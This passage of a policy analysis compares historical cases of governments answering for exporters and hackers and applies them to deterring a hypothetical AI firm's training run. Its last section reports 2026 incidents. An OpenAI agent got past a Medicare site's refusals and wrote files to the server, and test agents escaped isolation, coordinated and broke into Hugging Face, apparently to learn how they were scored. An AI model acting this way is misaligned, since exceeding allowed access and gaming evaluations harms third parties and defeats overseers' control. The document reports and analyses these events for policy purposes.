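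The reforms also came too late to stop Imhausen from helping Libya. In March 1990 a mysterious fire reportedly destroyed the Rabta plant, which Washington had blamed the German government for helping to build. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, accused the United States and Germany of sabotage.

### Pakistan and A. Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, whom many Pakistanis revered as the father of their country's atomic bomb, ran a state nuclear laboratory named after him and passed nuclear weapons technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan removed him from the laboratory in 2001 under American pressure, according to Newsline (2004), but he kept a government post.

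The government dismissed him from that post at the end of January 2004. Officials then announced that he had signed a 12-page confession, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani nuclear scientist confesses to sharing secrets*. On 4 February he apologized on state television and said that no government official had ever authorized what he did. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day and blamed greed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistan and its proliferator*.

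The Pakistani government disowned Khan outright, even though he was a government employee and not a private businessman. Musharraf insisted that no official or soldier had been involved. Most defence analysts doubted that Khan could have sold nuclear secrets without the knowledge of the senior officers who controlled the programme. Fox News reported that Khan, while still under house arrest, withdrew his statement that he alone was responsible. Musharraf told The Washington Times (2010) that the "massive network" for acquiring bomb technology had belonged to the Pakistani government and its intelligence service. He still denied knowing about the sales.

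The United States accepted the denial. It needed Pakistan's help in the war in Afghanistan and against al-Qaeda. The Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets* describes how President George W. Bush avoided criticizing Musharraf or the pardon. Both governments could treat the matter as one man's crime. The secret wars that Carson studied ended in similar bargains, in which both sides went along with a story that perhaps neither believed.

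The White House announced that the network no longer existed. Pakistan kept Khan under house arrest until 2009 and changed its export controls, the subject of Lin's *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls*. But outsiders had to rely largely on Pakistan's own account. Musharraf had refused to allow an independent inquiry, hand over documents or let the United Nations supervise the nuclear programme, according to China Daily (2004). By disowning Khan, Pakistan helped to end the sales while keeping its nuclear weapons and withholding what it knew about the sales.

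### Israel and NSO

NSO Group is an Israeli company that sells spyware, software that can secretly take over a phone. In early November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, on its trade blacklist. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), the department had evidence that the two companies supplied spyware to foreign governments, which used it against officials, journalists and others. The listing restricted American exports to both companies. These exports could include hardware, software and information the companies needed, according to Bing's *U.S. blacklists Israeli hacking tool vendor NSO Group* (2021).

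Israel's foreign minister, Yair Lapid, responded that NSO was a private company and that the blacklisting had nothing to do with government policy. This was only partly convincing, because Israeli companies need their government's approval to export spyware. *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE* reports the defence ministry's statement to Calcalist that Israel approves such exports only to government bodies. Japan could say that Toshiba Machine had misled it about what the machines could do, but a ministry that approves spyware exports would find it harder to claim ignorance.

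Later that month Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that the ministry had cut the number of countries to which Israeli companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37. The countries dropped included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Morocco and Mexico. Most of the remaining countries were in western Europe or the English-speaking world, according to Bloomberg Law's *Israel Cuts List of Countries for Cyber Exports, Calcalist Says* (2021).

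The evidence that the government gave in to the blacklisting is thin. VOI's *Israel Cuts Out Countries That Can Import Cyber Technology* observed that the newspaper did not name its source, and the ministry replied only that it constantly reviews its export policy. The new list dated from the start of November, about when the Commerce Department acted, but Calcalist could not establish whether the ministry had known that the blacklisting was coming. Shortening the list also does not, by itself, affect spyware that customers already have.

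### What moved them

| Host | American pressure | First response | Later response | Did the exports stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Protests, the privateering bill, talk of war | Pleaded that the law gave it no power | Detained the rams, passed a new law, paid damages | The rams never reached the Confederacy, but other ships did |
| Japan and Norway | Trade restrictions on the companies, calls for a ban | Condemned or investigated the companies | Penalties and stricter laws | Too late for machines already delivered |
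| West Germany | Public accusations backed by intelligence | Denied responsibility | Prosecutions and stricter laws | Too late for Rabta |
| Pakistan | Earlier pressure to remove Khan, little public blame | Disowned Khan | House arrest and new export controls | Probably, but without an outside inquiry |
| Israel | Trade blacklist | Called NSO private | Reportedly cut the list of permitted buyers | Unclear |

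Most of these governments first denied responsibility and later regulated, roughly the order the constructed example predicts as penalties rise. None is known to have tried concealment in between, but a government that successfully hid an export would never have become a famous case.

Proof mattered most in West Germany, where the government kept up its denials until it had examined the American evidence. Its own intelligence files then made them impossible to sustain. But Britain detained the rams without the proof its lawyers wanted, because it feared the consequences of another ship escaping. A host government can also demand proof as an excuse for delay, especially when only it can search the shipyard. The 1870 act addressed this by letting ministers act on reasonable suspicion. A licensing law for AI would need a similar power, since proof that a training run is dangerous may come only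 after the run succeeds.

American leverage over an ally seems to have worked best when the ally needed the United States more than the United States needed it. Japan and Norway depended on American protection and punished their companies severely. In 2004 the United States needed Pakistan's help and settled for a confession and a promise. A state that threatens the host of an AI firm could likewise settle for less if it depends on the host for chips or for help in a war.

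The trade restrictions on Toshiba and NSO hurt those companies specifically, so their governments could act against them without admitting fault themselves. Seward's privateers would have hurt British shipping in general. Some Liverpool merchants did turn against the shipbuilders, but for a different reason. The *Alabama* destroyed merchant ships so easily that they began to fear for their own. German voters and members of parliament also had their own reasons to want stricter controls. Foreign pressure was probably more effective where people at home already wanted the exports to stop, or soon came to. A rival that threatened Harrow's whole country might lose that support at home by uniting the public behind the company.

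Five chosen cases can't show how often such pressure succeeds. If 100 governments faced it and only 20 responded with stricter laws, historians might write about 10 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 80, because new laws and prosecutions leave many records. Governments would then have passed stricter laws in 10 of the 14 known cases, or 71%, although the true rate was 20%. Studies that cover many cases of pressure on governments reduce this problem, but they concern militants, banks and hackers more than exporters.

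The similarities among the cases also limit what can be learned from them about AI. The United States was the accuser in every case, and every host except Britain was an American ally or partner. None of the cases shows how a government responds when its main rival makes the demand. The British case comes closest, because Britain faced a real chance of war with the United States, but the two countries were not competing for military dominance and both wanted to avoid fighting.

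### Stopping a sale and giving up a programme

The biggest difference is what the accuser wanted the host to give up. Japan lost some Soviet orders, and West Germany lost the business of a few exporters. Neither government needed what the companies had sold. Some of the exports also harmed the host, since quieter Soviet submarines threatened Japan and Norway as well as the United States. Harrow's training run might bring its host great wealth and military power, so the host would be giving up something it wanted for itself.

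Only Pakistan had a strategic programme of its own at stake, and it protected that programme. Musharraf dismissed a national hero and confined him to his house, but he would not let the United Nations supervise the nuclear programme. The American government didn't make him choose between its support and nuclear weapons. If Harrow's host followed this example, it might punish an executive and forbid the company to sell its model abroad, but let the training continue.

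Buying an AI model, as Britain bought the rams, would also reassure a rival much less. The United States wanted to keep the ships from the Confederacy, and once the British government owned them, they no longer threatened the blockade. A rival that fears domination by Harrow's host would gain nothing if the host bought Harrow's model, because the host is the owner it fears.

Delay would also do more harm in Harrow's case. Britain could tighten its law eight years after the *Alabama* sailed and still prevent the next raider, and Japan could do the same for illegal sales six years after its first. If a training run gave Harrow's host a decisive lead, neither a later law nor an award of damages would restore the rival's old position.

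These cases are a better guide to disputes over AI exports than to demands to end the training run. The host could agree to stop Harrow from selling a hacking system to a hostile government, or to have it withhold the weights of a dangerous model, and still keep its own access to the technology. Ending the training run would require the host to give up that access, a sacrifice that none of these governments made.

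## Studies of pressure on governments over militants, banks and hackers

Foreign pressure on governments over armed groups, illicit money and hackers is common enough for researchers to compare many cases. Their studies give a better idea of when governments comply, and how much of that compliance is real, than the famous scandals do.

### Armed groups and strong regimes

In 2006 Israel bombed Lebanon and demanded that its government "take responsibility" for Hezbollah, a Lebanese militia that had attacked Israel across the border. Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili wondered why anyone expected this to work, since the Lebanese state was known to be weak and Hezbollah was strong. They use the term triadic coercion for punishing a state to make it act against an armed group on its soil. Their book *Triadic Coercion* (2018) covers seventy years of Israeli pressure on Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Lebanon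 and the Palestinian Authority and, briefly, the cases of India and Turkey.

Their main finding is that the method can succeed only if the host regime is strong enough. Its leaders have to be united enough to put national security ahead of public opinion, and its police and officials have to be able to carry out an unpopular order. A weak regime may be unable to obey, even though a threatening state would rather face a weak opponent in most disputes.

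In the early 1950s, for example, Palestinians crossed into Israel from Egyptian-controlled territory, sometimes to attack soldiers or civilians, and Israel retaliated against Egyptian state targets. Two very different Egyptian regimes wanted to stop the raids but could not. After the Suez War of 1956, President Nasser had much more authority at home, and his government prevented attacks from its side of the border. Political Violence at a Glance's *Israel's Next War with Hezbollah* describes a similar change in Syria, where Israeli retaliation failed in the 1960s but threats worked on the stable Assad regime of the 1970s.

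The Egyptian case doesn't isolate the effect of strength, though. Israel had just shown what its army could do, so Nasser had more to fear as well as more power to act. United Nations peacekeepers also patrolled the Gaza frontier for the next ten years and may have contributed to the outcome.

A government strong enough to comply may not want to. South Asian Voices' *Analyzing Triadic Coercion in South Asia* applies the theory to India's pressure on Bhutan and Pakistan and again finds that the host's strength matters. But India accuses Pakistan of sponsoring the militants, and a government that wants to keep an armed group can use strong institutions to protect it. Harrow's host government might likewise be able to stop the run but not want to.

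Pearlman and Atzili also argue that states keep punishing hosts too weak to obey because of strategic culture, a set of shared beliefs that makes hitting the host seem right whether or not it works. During the 2006 war, a minister asked the Israeli chief of staff, Dan Halutz, whether the Lebanese government could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to. Halutz reportedly answered that this was "not my business." Before the war, Hezbollah had been killing about four Israelis a year in border clashes. The war killed 165, about as many as forty years of clashes at that rate. Pearlman and Atzili found no evidence that Israeli leaders had made such a comparison.

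Harrow's host would find it very hard to satisfy a rival that thought this way. If the rival didn't care whether the host could comply, or had tried to, the host would have no reason to regulate Harrow rather than openly defend it.

*Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations* (2023) adds that success depends on how much leverage the intermediary has over the final target. In one of its three cases, a rare instance of one superpower yielding to another, the Soviet Union got the United States to restrain Israel in 1973. Israel relied on American weapons, but a host government usually has at least as much leverage over a company. However, the United States had its own reasons to want the fighting to end, and pressing Israel to stop did not reduce American military power.

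### Rewards, penalties and shared interests

Threats are only one way to get a reluctant government to act. *Proxy Wars* (Berman and Lake 2019) uses nine case studies, from Denmark under the Nazis to contemporary Afghanistan, to examine how powerful states get local governments and other proxies to suppress violence. It treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which the principal wants a job done and the agent does the work, bears the burden and has its own aims. In the AI case, the rival would be the principal and Harrow's host the agent.

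Proxies usually complied when the powerful state tailored its rewards and punishments to the proxy's domestic politics. A rival should therefore find out what keeps the host's ministers in office. Sanctions on Harrow's investors may put little pressure on a government whose voters dislike those investors. An offer to limit the rival's own training runs might be more effective, since ministers could present it to voters as a victory.

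Berman and Lake also find that when the danger to the powerful state grew, or the job became more burdensome for the proxy, the powerful state offered stronger incentives and the proxy tried harder. But if the two sides' interests were too far apart, the powerful state had to act directly or admit that working through the proxy was hopeless. Under MAIM, direct action would mean sabotage. As in Wolford and Rider's model, the rival is more likely to get the host's cooperation if both governments fear that Harrow will lose control of its system than if the host hopes to dominate the rival.

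The main weakness of *Proxy wars* as a guide to AI is that the powerful states it studies were usually much stronger than their proxies. Some of these states could arm, pay or replace their proxies, but no country has that kind of power over the United States or China. Padró i Miquel and Yared, who built the formal model of indirect control, also co-wrote the book's introduction, so its cases are probably better seen as applications of a theory than as an independent test of it.

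### Listing countries with weak rules on illicit money

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has 39 members and sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its standards aren't legally binding, but since February 2010 it has regularly published a list of countries whose rules fall short of them. Most of these countries are on what bankers call the grey list, which sets out the problems each country has promised to fix and imposes no formal penalty.

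In a 2023 talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse reported that in 2009 none of the countries that FATF would later list had a strong law against terrorist financing, compared with about 20% of the countries it never listed. Within 60 months of being listed, almost all the listed countries had passed one. Unlisted countries had only about a 25% chance of passing one over a similar period.

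Morse also says that listing made a country eight times as likely to adopt such a law. This is roughly consistent with adoption by almost 100% of listed countries and 25% of unlisted ones if "eight times" refers to the rate of adoption in any given month, not the total share of countries that adopted a law. If 75% of unlisted countries still have no strong law after 60 months, a rate eight times as high would leave 0.75⁸, or about 10%, of listed countries without one.

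The effect works mainly through banks. Regulators fine banks that fail to check risky customers, and the list gives banks an easy way to identify them. Payments to a listed country become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks stop doing business there. Local banks then ask their government for stricter rules, which companies rarely do. In the Philippines, the firms that handle money sent home by workers abroad were important advocates of reform. The countries that relied most on cross-border banking complied fastest.

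Morse's earlier article, *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), sets out two conditions for this. The organization that makes the list has to be credible, and the countries on it have to be competing for capital. Not every list meets these conditions. Zerden (2022), in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, discusses a failed rival list that the European Commission drew up in 2019.

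The comparison overstates the effect of listing because FATF doesn't choose countries at random. The listed countries had the weakest rules and the most to fix, and FATF told each of them what to change. But none of them had strong laws at first and nearly all did later, while countries that had started ahead moved slowly. That seems unlikely to have happened without the list.

Researchers disagree about whether listing costs a country much money. Morse estimated that it reduced lending from foreign banks by about 14%. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned whether markets were enforcing the rules. When they later reran Morse's analysis, they found that gaps in the data had cut the number of listed countries in it from 47 to ten. Filling out the sample raised the number of quarterly observations from 656 to 2,680 and shrank the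 estimated fall to under 3%, which could easily be due to chance. They found no systematic harm to other investment or to World Bank aid. They argue that banks learn little from a list of countries because they have many competing lists and can buy detailed risk profiles of individual customers.

A newer study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), does find a cost. It examined the dates on which FATF published its decisions and used machine learning to choose among many possible control variables. Grey-listing reduced money flowing into a country by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, mostly in emerging economies and those more open to trade. After FATF removed a country from the list, only 40% to 70% of the loss came back, so a country that had lost 2% of quarterly GDP would recover 0.8 to 1.4 points by complying.

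This is a problem for anyone who wants to use markets to pressure an AI host. A government can lift its own sanctions when it gets what it asked for, but it can't order banks and investors to return. Morse makes a similar point about the companies that left Russia after it invaded Ukraine. If Harrow's host expects the damage to last even if it gives in, it has less reason to do so.

If Case-Ruchala and Nance are right, on the other hand, many governments rewrote their laws to avoid a penalty that hardly existed. That would suggest a threat can work for years as long as people believe it, though a host government with good economists might eventually check whether the penalty is real.

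### Laws that change little

Passing a law is easier than enforcing it. FATF began to rate how well countries' systems worked in practice as well as what their laws said, and FATF (2022) reported the results. According to Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says*, 52% of countries had the laws they needed to find out who really owns or controls a company, but only 9% met the standard for effectiveness in this area. Lancaster University's *Strengthening Nigeria’s anti-money laundering framework* says that grey-listing reduces foreign investment and leads to superficial compliance.

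Some of this gap may come from a lack of money or trained staff rather than bad faith. Morse also notes that terrorist attacks tend to become fewer and less deadly after a country adopts a comprehensive law on terrorist financing. But she warns that this is only a correlation, since a government that passes such a law may already be fighting terrorism in other ways. It is even harder to tell whether the rules reduce laundering, because nobody has good data on how much money criminals launder.

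A rival would have the same trouble judging a licensing law for AI. It could count the countries that had passed one and read the requirements, but it couldn't easily count the training runs the law had prevented. The host could then have both a respectable law and an undeclared training run, a combination that worked well for it in the constructed example.

### Chinese hacking before and after 2015

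Most of the governments under pressure in these studies were far weaker than the United States or China. The dispute over Chinese hacking of American companies is closer to the AI case, because one great power pressed another for several years. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced years of theft from businesses to Unit 61398 of China's army. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman dismissed such accusations as unfounded and unprofessional.

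On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for commercial gain, or knowingly help others to do so. The promise didn't cover ordinary spying on governments and armies.

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 groups that the company suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests. Starting in early 2013, FireEye found 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them into the networks of American organizations. The number of break-ins in progress each month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90% over two years and reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China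 appeared to be keeping its promise.

But the fall began more than a year before the promise. FireEye's chronology makes it possible to compare the explanations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | Mandiant exposes Unit 61398 |
| February 2014 | Xi takes charge of a new central group on internet security |
| May 2014 | The United States charges five Chinese army officers with hacking |
| Mid-2014 | Break-ins begin to fall |
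| April 2015 | Obama authorizes sanctions against hackers |
| September 2015 | American officials prepare sanctions, then Obama and Xi reach their agreement |
| December 2015 | China reorganizes its army and raises the status of its cyber forces |

Neither the agreement nor the army reorganization can have started the decline, because both came after it began. The timing does fit the American charges and Xi's efforts to centralize control, which included a campaign against officials and officers who used state resources for their own purposes. An army hacker who stole designs for a friendly company on the side would have been an obvious target of that campaign. FireEye credits American pressure, public exposure and Xi's reforms together. With only one country and one decline to study, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

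Break-ins may also have fallen less than FireEye's count suggests, because FireEye could count only those it detected, mostly on its customers' networks. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports a common view that the groups were making less of the noise that had made them easy to detect, and an expert's opinion that China had moved from "vacuum cleaner" espionage to more precise theft. If the hackers made half as many break-ins and each was a fifth as likely to be detected, FireEye would have seen a 90% fall.

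Some of the hacking moved to other countries. Reuters also quoted a researcher at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, who had seen a flurry of new spying on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. FireEye found that one group had stopped breaking into American organizations but still used hacked servers in the United States to attack others. Thirteen groups continued to break into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan after the agreement. Some of these groups were interested in navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses, so even proof that they had stolen it might not show that China had broken the agreement.

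### Contractors

Later cases drew attention to private companies. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a worldwide hacking campaign. It alleged that they worked for a company in Tianjin and acted with the local office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

In February 2024 an unknown person published internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked for the Chinese police and intelligence services. The Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two police officers in March 2025. It said the company sometimes broke into networks on government orders and sometimes on its own initiative, in which case it then tried to sell what it had stolen to government offices. The company charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox.

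The leaked files were mostly about foreign governments, telephone companies and dissidents, so they are weak evidence that China broke its promise about trade secrets. They are better evidence of how a state can buy hacking from companies without directing all of their work. It isn't clear that China used contractors in response to American pressure. In 2016, FireEye had already included contractors, patriotic hackers and criminals among the Chinese groups, and doubted that the government directed them all to the same degree.

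i-Soon is a working example of Patell and Guest's worry that a government may buy what an independent company makes. If Harrow started its run in the hope of such a sale, its host could truthfully say that it hadn't ordered the run.

### Does a proxy still give deniability?

Governments are commonly thought to use private hackers because they can deny responsibility for them. The political scientist Justin Canfil has questioned both how well investigators detect a government's involvement and whether the practice still benefits governments. His earlier article, *Honing Cyber Attribution*, sets out a way to judge whether a state is complicit in an attack. Investigators tend to assume that a sophisticated attack came from a government. Canfil argues that this overlooks governments that help or hire private groups.

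In *The Illogic of Plausible Deniability* (2022), Canfil argues that proxy conflict in cyberspace may no longer pay. The constructed example's terms can show how this might happen. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the victim punishes a state that attacks directly, *q*₂ the chance if the state uses a proxy, *P* the penalty, and *A* the cost of relying on people who may steal for themselves or leak their files. The proxy is worth using only if

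(*q*₁ − *q*₂)*P* > *A*.

With a penalty of 50 and *A* equal to 5, a proxy that lowers the chance of punishment from 90% to 60% reduces the state's expected penalty by 15. This is well above *A*, so the proxy is worth using. If victims learn to blame the state behind the proxy and *q*₂ rises to 85%, the reduction is only 2.5, which is less than *A*, and the state would do better to use its own staff.

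Russia evidently still sees some advantage in using proxies. Hakmeh et al. (2026), in *Holding cyber proxies to account*, find that Russia's mix of criminals, companies, activists and semi-autonomous groups complicates attribution and gives Moscow "calibrated deniability." Some of these groups take orders from the government and others are only tolerated by it, so a victim may know that an attack came from Russia and still be unsure how far to blame the government. Even if nobody believes the denial, that doubt may delay a response or divide the victim's allies.

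Harrow has an address and a very large data centre, so its host government couldn't pretend not to know who was running the project. The host could deny only that it controlled the project. Since it has legal power over everything Harrow does at home, that denial would probably lose credibility quickly once the rival had complained in private and given the host time to act. The host could plausibly deny responsibility for longer if one of Harrow's AI agents carried out an attack, because investigators would first have to work out whether the agent was following orders, had malfunctioned or was under a thief's control.

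### What a strong host would probably do

A strong state with capable AI firms would probably respond to serious pressure by restricting the conduct that bothers foreigners most and is visible from abroad, while keeping the underlying capability. In 2015, for example, China promised to give up one use of hacking but kept its hackers. A host might similarly forbid Harrow from letting its models attack foreign companies, and enforce the rule fairly well, without slowing the training run.

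Some of the remaining work would then become harder to see. The hacking evidence makes this likely but doesn't prove it, because hackers may also have adopted quieter methods to get past better defences. The comparison with hacking may even overstate how much the rival could detect. American companies could find and count intruders on their own networks, but nobody outside Harrow would find traces of its run on their computers.

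Pressure could also encourage a partial state takeover. Xi's reforms brought scattered hacking units under tighter control, which may have reduced freelance theft, but they were also meant to make the army better at cyber warfare. If Harrow's host tightened its control for similar reasons, the rival might suffer fewer accidents and unauthorized attacks but face a more capable state programme. This would benefit a rival that mainly feared Harrow's carelessness but threaten one that feared domination.

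Governments are more likely to defend AI development openly than they were to defend hacking. Beijing denied stealing trade secrets and never claimed a right to do it. Governments generally regard training an AI model as legitimate, so Harrow's host might see no need to deny it.

The work on armed groups mainly shows that the United States and China couldn't claim for long that they were too weak to control their AI firms. It is much less useful for judging whether they would want to comply, since a militia rarely offers its host as much as a leading AI company does. The findings on FATF apply best to smaller countries that host data centres and depend on foreign chips and capital. These countries might quickly pass whatever law a credible list required. The leading AI powers are in a stronger position, more like that of the rich countries that run FATF. Germany was slower to adopt a comprehensive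 law on terrorist financing than some of the countries on FATF's list, and Morse notes that gaps in American rules on trusts and real estate still help people hide money in the United States.

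## How the United States has responded over its AI firms

The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies, so its government is more likely than any other to have to answer for one. It had several occasions to do so in 2026, when AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into other organizations' computers while working for OpenAI and other American companies. At least one victim was an allied government.

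### The Medicare breach

On 18 June, OpenAI researchers asked an unreleased model to look into public spending on medicines. The model first tried an Australian health institute without success, then moved on to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the model got around the site's repeated refusals, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to the server.

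The damage was slight, as the portal held spending figures and similar statistics, and the government found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. Australian officials were angrier about the delay. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, while reviewing billions of agent runs, and told Australia on 10 September. According to *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026), the company took 54 days to notice the breach and another 30 to tell the Australian government.

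OpenAI gave notice by emailing an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. OpenAI had roughly 75 employees in Australia and a lobbying firm under contract, so it could easily have phoned someone. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. Government aides worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

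Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it on 24 September in New York, where he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were attending the United Nations General Assembly. Albanese had spoken to Altman that day to express "extreme concern" and complain about the delay. He also announced a taskforce, led by his department, which included Australia's signals intelligence agency and its AI Safety Institute. It would review how the government handles such incidents and consider new laws. The government would also seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

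In early October, White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had apologized to members of the Australian parliament. On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the taskforce's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties. One recommendation suggests a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). When a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly.

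### Whom Australia held responsible

Australian ministers publicly blamed OpenAI, not the American government. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the breach a warning about technology "being developed without safeguards," according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), but he didn't accuse Washington of failing to require safeguards.

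No other government seems to have blamed Washington either. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, France asked for clear standards of liability for AI-related cyber incidents, according to White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*. France did not present this as a complaint against the United States. *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, does not mention the American government. This may be partly because Altman attended a White House state dinner for President Xi Jinping on the same day, and the two governments had agreed that month to set up their channel for AI incidents.

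Washington, for its part, appears to have made no public comment on the Medicare breach. Nobody had publicly asked it to explain anything.

Australia had good reasons to go straight to OpenAI. Complaining to the White House looked unpromising. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had already objected to Australia's ban on social media for under-16s and had called its plans for user safety rules "censorship." Australia could also put pressure on OpenAI without any help, because the company was a partner in a planned 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney that still needed state approval. Anthropic had a partner for an even larger one in Queensland. The taskforce's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C),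 recommends encouraging AI firms to set up research and safety work in Australia "in order to maximise leverage."

This complicates the idea that a government will hold the host responsible because a foreign company has little to lose. OpenAI had business to lose in Australia, and that mattered because it could promise the faster notice and better safeguards Australia wanted without giving up anything important. A rival government that wanted Harrow to abandon its most valuable training run would need a much larger threat, and it might have no building permits to refuse. The Medicare case is therefore weak evidence about what China would do. Australia is also an ally, the harm was minor, and nobody suspected the White House of wanting information about Australians' spending on medicines.

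The 54 days OpenAI took to notice what its own agent had done are more worrying. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, and Chinese engineers had traced it to OpenAI in July, OpenAI would have found no record of an incident and might have wrongly denied it. American officials might have repeated the denial in good faith. Chinese officials would then have had evidence of an intrusion and what looked like a coordinated lie about it. The delay was also almost as long as the 56 days Harrow's host has to satisfy its rival.

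### Hugging Face and the question of liability

In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

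Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three other organizations during testing, and Meta and Google reported incidents of their own. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports what American officials said about punishment. FBI Director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would pursue people who build models intending to commit a crime. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate violations of criminal law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed the exemption from liability that he said the AI labs were asking for.

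Patel's standard would probably excuse every one of these incidents, because nobody seems to have built the models to break into anything. In the earlier export cases, Japan and West Germany could convict executives because the executives had knowingly deceived officials. An AI company that loses control of an agent may not have lied to anyone. The Geneva tribunal's standard for the *Alabama*, which required care in proportion to the risk, would fit such accidents much better than a test of criminal intent. It would also give a rival more reason to expect fewer accidents.

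The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over the escaped agents. The investigation could reveal facts that rivals would like to know. But METR wrote the most useful public account of the Hugging Face break-in, and being investigated may make it more cautious about what it publishes. Foreign governments would then have to rely more on spying or on the companies' own accounts.

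### The company accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Most of what the White House did in autumn 2026 was too loose to count as regulation, because it did not bind the companies.

Around the end of September, President Trump met the heads of leading AI companies and announced a safety accord. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) describes a one-page document with no penalties and no timeline. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign. The companies would in effect police themselves, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

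A rival learns little from such a promise, because the accord has no penalties and a company that plans to ignore it can sign as easily as one that plans to keep it. The refusals are slightly more informative. If two of the largest technology companies would not sign even a one-page accord without penalties, a rival may doubt that the White House could get them to accept something stricter.

On 4 October Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force": Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, and is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organizations, among others.

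The force has no budget or statutory authority. It can meet and give advice, but nothing it produces can bind a company unless another part of the government acts on it. Its members have powers in their own jobs. For example, Ferguson's agency can demand documents from OpenAI, and the intelligence agencies that Clayton oversees could help check on foreign projects. A foreign government with a complaint about an American lab might also find it useful to have four known people to contact. However, two of the four work in intelligence and defence, so a rival could equally see the force as the start of a national project.

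The name may make this worse. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." In American politics this is mostly branding, but MAIM is about preventing a rival from building superintelligence, and Trump's announcement said the force would ensure America continues to lead the world in it. Chinese analysts who follow American politics will know the word now covers customer service chatbots, but they will find it harder to notice if an American official uses it in the old sense.

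Trump's views changed during these weeks. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax," according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but added, "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

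It is better for stability that the president accepts some guardrails than none. But the condition about China suggests that the United States will restrain its companies while it is comfortably ahead and stop if China catches up, which is when Chinese leaders would most want the restraint to hold. Patell and Guest's type-shift problem is usually about elections, but here the same president took noticeably different positions within ten weeks, so a rival would be unwise to plan around any one of them.

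### State laws and lawsuits

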